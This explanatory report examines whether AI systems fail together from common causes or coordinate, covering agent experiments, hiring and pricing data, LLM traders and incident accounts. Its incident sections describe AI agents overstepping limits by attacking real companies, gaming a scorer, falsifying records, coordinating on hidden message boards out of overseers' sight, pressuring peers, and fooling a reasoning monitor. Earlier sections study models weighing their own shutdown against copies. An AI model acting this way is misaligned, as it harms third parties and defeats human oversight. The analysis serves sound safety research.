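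The agents sometimes reached a truce that their users may not have wanted. In several runs with Mythos 5, the three agents held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. The Rust agent looked for a measure of speed that would seem neutral but favor its own entry. The agents coordinated successfully, but they did so by having the two losers accept the result and abandon the tasks their users had given them.

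### Why an agent helps its copy

An agent may help another because it values the other's success, because it expects something in return, or because they share a goal. Perrault and Wilder designed experiments in which these motives lead to different choices. The agent earns credits by doing tasks, pays 10 credits a round for computing power, and shuts down if its balance falls below zero. It repeatedly chooses between two options that affect itself and another model.

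The researchers changed the payoffs, sometimes offering the other model more of the kind of task it prefers instead of credits. Giving away credits could be an investment, since credits may be useful later, but giving a pleasant task is less likely to bring anything in return. The researchers also changed whether future partners would see the agent's choices. If an agent is more generous when they will, it is probably acting partly for its reputation.

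The third change was to how the prompt described the other model, which it called the agent's "own continuation" in one condition and a "fork" of the agent in another. In both conditions, the prompt then stated in identical words that the other model had the same weights and context. An agent that cared only about practical consequences should treat the two alike. If the agent treats them differently, something other than a calculation of benefits affects its choice, but equal treatment is inconclusive because the agent may value both equally.

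GPT Sol 5.6 valued a credit for its continuation or its fork as highly as a credit for itself. But in another test, it had 9 credits left and could either take 1 more and survive, or take none and shut down while the continuation or fork received 10,000. It often accepted shutdown for a continuation but almost never for a fork.

Perrault and Wilder take this as evidence that the model places some value on the other instance for its own sake, depending on how close the two seem. Another reading is that "continuation" suggests the agent itself will live on, so accepting shutdown is not much of a sacrifice. Consistent with this, the model was also quite willing to let its continuation shut down in exchange for 100 extra credits for itself, as though only their combined total mattered. The wording may have contributed too, because the general instructions in every prompt mentioned an agent's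 "own continuation" but never a fork.

Making its choices public led GPT Sol 5.6 to give other models more credits and more of their preferred tasks, but did not make it more willing to accept its own shutdown. GLM 5.3 also became more generous to less closely related models when its choices were public. Both models therefore seem to have mixed motives, and reputation seems to matter more to them when they deal with partners they do not regard as close to themselves.

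The researchers also created a condition that gives copies a practical reason to help each other. They told the model in the prompt that it was in a simulated evaluation used for training, and that its reward would be its own average credits over many runs. Suppose two copies each get to choose, half the time, between taking 20 credits and giving the other 40. Each averages 10 credits if both always take and 20 if both always give. An agent that expects its copy to choose as it does should therefore give, by the same reasoning that favors cooperating with a copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

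GPT Sol 5.6 and GLM 5.3 did not reason this way. They became more selfish in this condition, even toward most copies. In the other conditions, Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly every partner, and publicity made little difference. The main exception was that Fable was more willing to let a model shut down if that model had spent its spare resources on video games. When dividing credits, Fable favored its continuation and its fork over other models only under repeated evaluation. In that condition, it also became more willing to let copies of itself shut down if this earned more credits, so it seems to have been maximizing the copies' total credits rather than protecting each copy.

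These results come from a simple, obviously artificial setting, and Perrault and Wilder warn that small changes in framing can greatly alter how current models behave. Refusals also left some gaps in the data. When its choices were public and its partner was its continuation, Fable refused to answer 43 of 48 questions about accepting its own shutdown.

The models' explanations of their choices only partly revealed their motives. Perrault and Wilder checked whether a change in behavior occurred mainly in responses that mentioned the relevant motive, such as reputation. For GLM 5.3, whose full reasoning they could read, it usually did. But GLM assigned tasks differently to the model that played video games, without clearly giving the gaming as its reason. The researchers had only summaries of the other two models' reasoning. Several changes in GPT Sol 5.6's behavior were barely visible in its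 summaries or missing from them. Fable's summaries were more informative but also missed some changes.

The models seldom mentioned being in a test, even when the prompt included this information. Under repeated evaluation, 46% of GLM 5.3's responses and 29% of Fable's mentioned an evaluation or simulation. GPT Sol 5.6 mentioned one in only 4 of 400 responses across all conditions. If a model doesn't mention a test, that is therefore poor evidence that it believes its choices have real consequences. Likewise, a model may take another agent into account without mentioning it.

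## Field evidence from hiring, pricing and trading

Outside the laboratory, researchers have to rely mostly on records of what AI systems decided. How much they can learn from these records about why systems behave similarly depends on how the systems work and on whether competitors have a reason to react to one another.

### Rejected by every employer

In 2023, Connor Toups and colleagues published an early study of commercial AI systems, though not of hiring tools. According to Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), they compared nine products for analyzing text, images and speech on 1.7 million items. Competing products all failed or all succeeded on the same item more often than independent errors would predict. When one company improved its product, the gains went mostly to people the other products already served correctly. The researchers did not know how the companies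 had trained their products, so they could not identify the cause, and hard items alone could produce the same pattern.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes records from pymetrics, a hiring software vendor. The records cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Applicants play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in its database. The model scores each application from 0 to 1 and does not recommend the roughly 42% that score below 0.5. The paper counts these as rejections because employers receive about 2,400 applications per position, more than recruiters can read.

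Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected by all four. If each position independently rejected 42% of its applicants, the figure would be about 3%. The researchers calculated a more exact baseline from each position's actual rejection rate, and the observed rate exceeded it for every number of applications. Of the people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, but this is only about 21 of 522 people.

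The models did not coordinate. Each one calculates its score from the applicant's games alone, so other employers' decisions could not change it. The data end with the models' recommendations, so they cannot show whether recruiters at different companies influenced one another afterwards.

Several common causes remain possible. Forty-two of the models served more than one employer, although few people applied to two employers with the same model. The vendor also built all its models by the same method. It reused each person's game results for up to 330 days, so one bad session could count against an applicant many times. Some people may also have been poor candidates for every job they applied for, but Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of ability to check this.

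To show that the shared vendor matters, they analyzed an earlier study in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 applications from invented people to 108 large US companies. Those companies presumably screened applicants in many different ways, and the share of applicants rejected everywhere closely matched what independent decisions would produce. But Kline and colleagues had made the invented applicants about equally appealing, apart from characteristics such as race, gender and age. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, this removed most of the variation in difficulty that makes separate judges fail together. Real applicants vary much more, so some would probably be rejected everywhere even if every employer used a different vendor. A fairer comparison would follow the same real applicants across employers with different vendors.

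Because the models are deterministic, Bommasani and colleagues could also test what would have happened if people had applied more widely. They had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models, and every applicant passed at least 52 of them. In a more realistic version, each person applied only to jobs that shared applicants with the jobs they had actually sought. A person then needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

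### How punishment can keep prices high

Sellers, unlike hiring models, have good reason to react to one another. Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each sells 12 − 2p + r units per round, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. If both charge 4, each earns 32, and neither can gain by changing its price alone. If both charge 6, each earns 36, which maximizes their combined profit. But either seller could then earn 40.5 by cutting its price to 4.5, which would reduce its rival's profit to 27.

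Now suppose the rival responds to any price cut by charging 4 for two rounds before returning to 6. The seller that cut its price gains 4.5 in the first round. In each of the next two rounds it can earn at most 32, 4 less than before, so the cut does not pay. This is tacit coordination, since each seller keeps its price high only because of how it expects the other to respond. Economists call it collusion even if it is legal. The learning algorithm in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) settled on a rule of this kind, with one round of punishment.

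In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported that simple algorithms can learn to charge high prices by trial and error. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from each action in each situation. Here the situation was the pair of prices from the previous round, and the action was one of 15 possible prices. After each round, the program updates one entry:

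new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

The learning rate α was 0.15, and the weight on future profits δ was 0.95. The program usually chose the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tried a random one, and did this less often as training went on.

Two such programs ended up charging well above the competitive price. Calvano and colleagues then forced one to cut its price for one round. Its rival cut its price too, and both prices soon rose again. The researchers took this as evidence that the programs had learned to reward high prices and punish cuts.

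### Genuine and spurious collusion

Pricing algorithms can charge high prices without punishing price cuts. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains that Calvano and colleagues later distinguished genuine collusion, which rewards and punishments sustain, from spurious collusion, in which the algorithms have merely failed to find profitable price cuts. Algorithms with no memory of past prices cannot punish a price cut, but spurious collusion occurs even among them, according to *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026).

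Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, examined whether Calvano and colleagues' original programs punish price cuts. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same simulated market, then stopped the learning and tested them. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the pairs averaged 0.67. They also reproduced the original result. When one program was forced to cut its price, its rival cut its own in 1,013 pairs, and the forced cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

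Further tests gave reasons to doubt that this was punishment. When the researchers forced one program to raise its price, the rival cut its own, much as it had after a price cut. They also tested each program against an opponent that kept its price high until it was undercut, then charged the competitive price forever. Within four rounds, 77% of the programs had undercut it. Finally, the researchers calculated that the most profitable series of prices each program could have charged against its partner would have raised its profits by 17.5% on average. This suggests that the partner's response didn't deter a well-planned cut, although it did deter a single clumsy one.

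The recovery of prices after a cut has a simpler explanation. In nine pairs out of ten, the two finished tables led back to the same prices, or the same cycle of prices, from every possible starting point, so the pair would have recovered from any disturbance. When the researchers paired programs from different training runs, the average price fell from 0.67 to 0.13 on the same scale. The programs had each adapted to one partner and had no general strategy for keeping prices high.

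The programs still meet the minimal definition of coordination, since each one bases its price on its rival's last price. But their reactions do not enforce the high price. Prices stay high because the programs stopped experimenting before they learned which prices would be profitable.

This conclusion applies to one simple algorithm in one simulated market, and even there the result depends on details such as the number of possible prices. With 200 instead of 15, the average fell from 0.64 to 0.23. Language models may behave differently because they can reason about a rival from the start, as the agents in Anthropic's pricing game did when they agreed on minimum prices.

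### Correlated price experiments

Karsten Hansen, Kanishka Misra and Mallesh Pai showed in 2021 that sellers can reach high prices even if their algorithms ignore competitors. Each algorithm in their model tries different prices and records the sales at each. The result depends on whether the sellers happen to run similar experiments at the same time.

In the example above, a seller that raises its price by 1 loses two sales if its rival's price stays the same, but only one if the rival also raises its price by 1 in the same round. A seller whose experiments always coincide with its rival's would therefore conclude that it sells 12 − p units at price p, and that its best price is 6. Both sellers would reach this conclusion separately and charge the monopoly price, although either could earn more by cutting its price to 4.5. More generally, if the rival's price tends to rise by k whenever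 the seller raises its own by 1, the seller will think that it loses only 2 − k sales.

Sellers' price experiments can coincide because their algorithms are similar. Two copies of a deterministic algorithm that start alike and see similar results will try the same prices in the same order. Random variation in sales makes their choices diverge, and with enough of it, prices in Hansen, Misra and Pai's model stay near the competitive level. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe a related explanation by Banchio and Mantegazza, in which algorithms that learn together make correlated errors in their estimates.

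The similar design of the algorithms is a common cause, but it has this effect only because the sellers share a market, where each one's sales depend on the other's price. The sellers do not coordinate, since neither algorithm predicts or watches its rival. For the same reason, a rule against monitoring competitors' prices would not help, though requiring each seller to time its experiments at random might.

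| | Does an algorithm react to its rival's price? | Could a seller gain by changing its prices? |
|---|---|---|
| Prices held up by punishment | Yes | No |
| Correlated price experiments | No | Yes |
| The pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained | Yes | Yes, in almost every pair |

### German gas stations

The best-known field evidence on algorithmic pricing comes from gas stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017, according to *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023). Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu published a study of these stations in 2024. They did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how a station set its prices, such as how often it changed them and how quickly it reacted to its neighbors. Stations that buy software may also differ from others in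 ways that affect profits, so the researchers used adoption decisions at the brand level to account for this.

Profit margins rose at stations with local competitors but not at stations without any. In areas with exactly two stations, margins rose only when both had adopted the software. In an early version of the study, this increase was 28% and began about a year after the second station adopted.

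The increase seems to depend on both stations using an algorithm, because better demand estimates alone should also have helped a station with no competitors or a lone adopter. The delay suggests that the algorithms needed time to learn. But both explanations of high prices predict this pattern. Punishing price cuts works only if the rival learns from the punishment, and experiments can be correlated only if both sellers run them. Their experiments would be more likely to coincide if both stations bought the same product.

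The study is therefore good evidence that pricing algorithms can weaken competition, but weak evidence of how. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that market data cannot settle the question, because they record only the prices the algorithms actually charged. Researchers would need cases in which something unrelated to the market, such as a typing error, changed one station's price. Even then, they would have to check whether the rival reacts differently to accidental increases and cuts.

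### Where the law draws the line

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Competitors who charge the same price without an agreement do not violate this section, even if each expects the others to follow. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain facts that suggest an agreement, and that parallel conduct alone is not enough. Whether there was an agreement is therefore a different question from whether similar behavior came from coordination or common causes. Two algorithms that keep prices up by punishing price cuts coordinate tacitly, but that alone does not make their owners parties to an agreement.

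When competing firms share a software supplier, lawyers compare the case to a wheel, with the supplier as the hub and its contracts with the firms as the spokes. The plaintiffs must also show a rim, meaning an agreement among the competitors themselves. When hotel guests sued a group of Atlantic City casino-hotels over their pricing software, the owners answered that businesses may separately choose the same service, according to Law360's *Karen Cornish-Adebiyi, et al v. Caesars Entertainment Inc, et al*.

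Federal appeals courts have reached different results in two cases about software from the same company, Cendyn. In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a case against hotels in Las Vegas. On July 29, 2026, the Third Circuit revived the other case, from Atlantic City. According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), it was the first federal appeals court to let a claim of algorithmic price-fixing get past the dismissal stage.

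According to Baker McKenzie's *Third Circuit revives algorithmic pricing case* (2026), the Third Circuit relied on three allegations: the competing hotels gave Cendyn current, non-public data on their prices and occupancy, received recommendations Cendyn generated from these data, and usually followed them. The court did not decide whether the hotels broke the law or how the software worked. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed* identifies the alleged pooling of confidential data as an important difference between the cases. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026) say in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels* that the Supreme Court may resolve the conflict.

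If each hotel's copy of the software used only that hotel's own data, the shared algorithm would be a common cause of similar prices. Pooling the hotels' data creates a channel for coordination, because the price the software recommends to one hotel can then depend on competing hotels' private information.

Similar claims against RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to landlords, have mostly ended in settlements. In October 2026, a federal judge approved about $360 million in settlements between renters and dozens of landlords, according to Law360's *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*. The states are still pursuing their own claims. The federal government's settlement with RealPage limits the software's use of competitors' recent non-public data, which reduces the information landlords share through it. Landlords can still use the same product, so their rents still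 have a common cause.

### Language models as traders

When several traders buy a share at the same time, the share may simply be cheap. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tried to remove this kind of agreement before measuring how similarly language models trade. Their evidence comes from simulations, not from a real market. They split each model's trade into two parts:

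trade = λ × (true value − price) + residual

The parameter λ measures how strongly a model responds to the gap between a share's value and its price, which is $20 if the share is worth $120 and costs $100. The researchers estimated λ separately for each model by regression, subtracted the predicted trades from the actual ones, and calculated the correlation between different models' residuals.

Seven models each traded in 64 scenarios that varied the gap, the recent price trend, the volatility and the opinions of analysts. Among the 21 pairs of models, those with more capable models had more strongly correlated residuals. Having the same provider made no detectable difference. Because of the correlation, averaging over any number of models could not reduce the variance of the residual below 0.010, compared with 0.021 for a single model.

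The residuals reflect more than shared training. All the models received the same price trends and analyst opinions, so responding sensibly to these in the same way would also make their residuals correlate. Capability may appear to matter more than it does, because weaker models can be more erratic, which lowers their correlations. If half the variance of each model's residual were random noise, two models with identical tendencies would have a correlation of only 0.5.

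The finding about providers is also weak. The models came from four companies, with no more than two from each, so at most three of the 21 pairs seem to have shared a provider. That is too few to rule out a substantial effect.

Ross and colleagues then had copies of one model trade in a simulated market alongside traders that bought and sold at random. The price followed the true value more closely as the share of language models rose. But when every model received eight comments each round claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high, the average gap between price and true value in a market of only language models was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders then moved the price in the right direction, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

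Ross and colleagues call this behavior coordination, but they did not test whether any agent took account of the others. The copies shared a model and read the same false comments, and both could have led them to act alike without coordinating. The study did not include markets with a mix of models, so it cannot show whether a mix would have reduced the damage.

Trading algorithms can also learn to avoid competing with one another. Fortune reported on a study from the Wharton School and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology in which AI trading agents in simulated markets began to collude without being told to.

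### When ChatGPT goes down

ChatGPT outages come closer to an experiment on a real market, because they suddenly remove a source of advice that many traders share. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) studied 21 outages during US stock trading hours in 2023 and 2024. For each of 2,340 stocks, it compared five-minute periods during an outage with the same times of day on the previous five trading days. Trading by individual investors fell by about 6% during the outages, so some of them had evidently been using ChatGPT to trade.

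Prices also moved together less during outages. A single common factor explained 11.4% of the variation in five-minute returns across the market, down from 17.0% in the comparison periods. Indirect measures based on trading volume suggested that investors disagreed more about individual stocks. When ChatGPT was available, price movements that followed heavy selling by individual investors tended to reverse within days, which He interprets as a shared overreaction rather than better use of information.

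The simplest explanation is a common cause, since investors who consult the same tool receive similar advice. These investors are people who use an AI system, not AI systems that trade. The study had no record of which investors used ChatGPT or what they asked it. The fall in trading may also explain part of the result, because individual investors who traded less could have had less effect on how prices moved together.

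In *When AI Fails*, Cao, Wang and Yang (2026) studied a natural experiment in the cryptocurrency market. Ballestero and colleagues cite the paper as field evidence that access to generative AI produced algorithmic monoculture there.

*AIDA* (2026) combines a registry of 5,868 AI outage incidents with trading records from two cryptocurrency networks, Ethereum and Base. During OpenAI outages, operators on Base deployed new trading programs at 76% of the usual rate, but programs already in use kept trading as before. If a language model had written the same flaw into many of these programs, they would still share it while the model was offline. A study that compares trading during outages with trading at other times would therefore miss this source of similarity.

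## Reports of real incidents

Market data record what AI systems did but seldom the messages they exchanged. After a single incident, investigators can often check whether the systems communicated, because developers keep logs of their messages and written reasoning. The systems had no contact with one another in some of the best-documented incidents and exchanged thousands of messages in others.

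### One faulty part, many failures

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers of its Falcon software. By Microsoft's estimate, 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, and airlines, hospitals and banks lost the use of their systems. The incident did not involve AI, but it is a clear example of correlated failure from a common cause. Each computer crashed because it read the same faulty file, and would have crashed even if every other computer had been switched off. The bug had been in the software since February, and the new file triggered it on all of them at once. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, and computers that connected later were unaffected.

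An AI developer can spread a fault in the same way. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had added training rewards, including one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and later said that the new rewards had weakened the one that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the new version was slightly off, but the results of OpenAI's standard tests and a trial with users had looked good.

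Instances in separate conversations could not have influenced one another, so the update explains why they all changed together. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28, and restoring the old version largely removed the new behavior. The reversal was close to an experiment because the users and their questions stayed much the same.

### Claude models that attacked real companies

The cause is less obvious in incidents that Anthropic discovered in July 2026, when it checked 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which a Claude model might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, and the company later found a fourth. In each test, the model had to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet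 access, but a setup error had left the connection open. In total, four models broke into real organizations' systems in seven runs. Each run involved a single instance, and Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other agents.

Four of the seven runs used Claude Opus 4.7 in the same exercise, where the fictional target happened to share its name with a real company's website. All four instances had trouble reaching the fictional target, found the real company and attacked it. They all eventually recognized that the company was real, but none stopped for that reason. The shared name explains why they attacked the same company, but not why they all continued after recognizing it was real.

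Other models reacted differently. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, and 15 real systems installed it. The model had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then convinced itself it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the computers was 2026. An internal research model decided it was using a replica of the entire internet. It stopped when it eventually realized that a company it had broken into was real.

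Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mainly to the faulty setup. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was also at fault. The models tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and they kept pursuing the task even when doing so could cause harm.

This conclusion rests partly on experiments in which Anthropic restarted models from points in the original runs and edited what they saw. Mythos 5 behaved almost the same when it saw clearer signs that its surroundings were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorized the attack. Anthropic also showed single pieces of evidence from the incident to fresh instances of Mythos 5, without the earlier context. These instances were much more likely to recognize that the system was real than the instance in the middle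 of the task had been.

Researchers can separate the effect of training from that of the setup by testing different models in the same setup. In a simulated exercise modeled on the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The models differ in their training, so training can make a large difference. The results may not carry over to real systems, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the exercise was a simulation.

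The attacks required both an open connection and a model that would use it, just as the CrowdStrike crash required both the bug and the file, so it makes little sense to assign each cause a percentage of the blame. Closing the connection would have prevented all four incidents. A more careful model or a prompt that specified which systems were off limits might also have prevented them.

Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions on the internet in a test where the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately given it access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that the Institute found no resulting harm and said the model did not escape its sandbox, the closed environment in which it ran. Because this was a different test, it cannot show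 how much the faulty setup contributed to Anthropic's incidents, but it makes it less plausible that operational errors alone explain them.

Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. The behavior did not become more common over the training runs Anthropic examined, and more alignment training reduced it. The bias could also affect oversight. A monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's argument that it was in a simulation also persuaded the monitor.

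### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent had to use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, but some found that they could leave messages in an internal service that supplied all of them with software.

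The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They report that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. About 95% of the attackers ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

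Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. Within hours they found a general method for working out the flags without solving the tasks. OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so they could have submitted their answers at once. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would reject flags obtained this way. This mistake had spread through the board along with the useful discoveries. Most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

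The agents divided the work. One with a large computing budget took over the notes of the agent that started the board, then sent out hundreds of assignments. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Some agents looked for login credentials, others tried to break into particular systems, and others tracked crashes. They used words such as HOLD and VETO to protect shared resources, and began signing messages cryptographically after one agent accidentally posted under another's name. They also got in one another's way. One announced a risky step and gave the others only about 40 seconds to object.

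Some experiments required an agent to risk its own task, for example by shutting down the program it was supposed to break into. Coordinators had recruiters look for volunteers, preferably agents with little of their budget left. One volunteer tried to force its environment to restart and never returned, and the others warned everyone not to repeat the test. Another, with a very large budget left, hesitated but agreed to end its run after others pressed it.

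The volunteers may have given up little, since many believed that the scorer would reject them anyway for having already seen the flag. An outside observer cannot easily tell whether they acted out of concern for other agents or because they thought they had nothing left to lose. Perrault and Wilder's experiments on helping copies were meant to address this problem. At least one agent weighed the risk to its own task and backed out.

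Few agents refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues describe one that stayed out of the attack entirely because it judged the activity malicious. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but continued the attack in other ways. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes agents that withdrew. No agent tried to alert a human, and a search of the transcripts found only three to six that considered it.

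The attack passes the test for coordination because several decisions depended directly on other agents' messages. One agent asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first did not send the email. OpenAI also describes an agent that reasoned it should not run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

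The investigation had important limits. Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, most of them very long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They had no access to the research model, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified, apparently as small tests. The data covered more than 90% of the activity on the board in the period studied but excluded agents that never used the board.

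### What shared training contributed

The METR and Redwood investigation did not cover how this behavior arose in training, but OpenAI's report provides some evidence. Agents had set up a message board in May, which OpenAI unknowingly erased on July 6 when it rebuilt the service after an outage. By July 8, agents with no access to the old messages had built a new board. OpenAI says the research model was in training while the first board existed, so its weights may have preserved the habit after the messages were gone. But agents apparently invented the first board without an earlier one to learn from, so the July agents may have reinvented the idea.

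The agents' common surroundings and search habits can explain how they met, without any agent predicting where the others would go. Similar agents might also be good at guessing where others will look, as they are when they pick the same number. The agent that started the main board did act on an expectation about other agents. It had noticed that others were using the service, and reasoned that they might have related tasks and that it could leave messages for them there. Those that replied had mostly come to the service looking for ways to cheat, since it was one of the few tools they could reach, and found the messages by chance. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted.

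Some inventions appeared more than once without any sign of copying. The founder of the main board did not know that agents had started another one about five hours earlier. Two agents separately thought of creating a personal mailbox, also about five hours apart. At least three agents found ways to falsify records before another agent's method became popular. Shared training or similar problems probably explain these repeated inventions, while communication helped particular versions spread. For example, one agent inspected a new mailbox seven minutes after its creation and copied the design.

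OpenAI attributes the messaging to training with subagents, which are agents that another agent launches to do part of its task. OpenAI trains its most advanced models to communicate with subagents through an official tool, and believes the models extended this behavior to unofficial channels. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more common.

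Such training might also teach an agent to treat another agent's message as an order, which would fit the response to "GO". But obedience does not seem to be the main reason agents joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and each agent could have more than one reason.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
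|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Because of an assignment or division of labor | 25 |
| To reset the program the agent had to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues did not check these classifications closely, and an agent may defer to others without writing that it does. Still, the figures suggest that most agents joined because they thought the attack would help with their own tasks.

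OpenAI's explanation remains a hypothesis. Training had also rewarded some agents for cheating and for probing systems they were not supposed to touch, and the probing increased over the same kind of training run. To isolate the effect of subagent training, OpenAI would have to compare otherwise similar models with and without it, giving them the same tasks and the same opportunity to communicate.

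### Did the board attract agents that were already cheating?

The board might simply have brought together agents that were already misbehaving, and there is good evidence of such selection. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A task from this group was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part.

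At the height of the attack, more than 90% of the agents active on the board took part. This figure does not apply to all the agents in the test. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, for example, only 6% of them used the board.

However, agents that ran on the research model had the same weights, so those on the board had no more of a built-in tendency to cheat than the rest. They differed in their tasks, their budgets and chance events during their runs. Many of the others might have behaved the same way if given an impossible task and enough time.

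Selection also does not explain how quickly agents' behavior changed once they were on the board. On July 10, an agent took up a request from the board and found working credentials for Hugging Face. The next morning it found a way to read files on the company's servers, and another agent confirmed the method. The share of active agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to more than 90%. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that even a long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

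Some agents took similar unauthorized actions without help. In May, an OpenAI agent looking for a missing file used someone else's exposed Hugging Face credential, and the Claude models attacked real companies on their own. The board's main effect may therefore have been to give agents better means of attack and a common target. Researchers could compare what each agent did before and after it found the board, but they would have to account for agents taking more risks the longer they worked.

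### A second message board

In September 2026, the Nightingale collective, a group of researchers, reported another case in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. Fortune (2026) reports that agents had communicated for roughly two months through DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki. They exchanged thousands of messages, according to Willison (2026) in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. Another news report, *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, says they posted under 3,700 names theychose themselves over six weeks. The number of agents is uncertain because one agent can use several names. The researchers attribute the agents to OpenAI based on evidence such as visits from internet addresses the company owns, but TechSpot notes that nobody had independently confirmed the attribution.

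These agents shared answers with one another during a timed test of web research. The messages affected what they did, as on the earlier board. When one agent posted a trick for getting around its restrictions, another reported using it successfully 14 minutes later, according to TechSpot.

These agents had a different task from those that attacked Hugging Face and met in a different place. If the two groups had no contact, each turned a shared space into a message board without getting the idea from the other's messages. That would make it less likely that the Hugging Face case was a fluke of one test.

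Even then, the two cases would not be independent evidence about AI agents in general, because both groups apparently ran on OpenAI models. If training led one model to leave messages in shared spaces, it may well have led related models to do the same. Shared training would then be a common cause of coordination in both groups, even if neither group had any information about the other.

Small resemblances between the groups are weak evidence of contact. The agents that attacked Hugging Face began their messages with "zz", and an agent on the wiki gave a backup page a name starting with "ZZZ". But the wiki agent chose that name because a moderator was deleting the agents' pages in alphabetical order.

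It is also unclear how so many agents ended up on the same obscure wiki. Training may have taught later agents where to look. Similar agents may also have run similar searches and found the same editable page, or guessed that others would find it. Agents also reached at least 12 other websites, according to *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026). Volunteers began finding additional sites within hours of the first report, according to *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026).

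Researchers could test for a shared habit with an experiment like those on focal points. They would ask new instances of the model to choose a website where they can post a note, first without mentioning other agents and then telling the instances that the goal is to meet other agents.

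## Arguments about which of the two could cause a catastrophe

None of these incidents was a disaster from which humanity could not recover, so claims about what could cause such a catastrophe rest mostly on argument. Some researchers think many AI systems failing at the same time would be enough to cause one. Others worry more about systems that coordinate, and several recent writers expect the two to combine.

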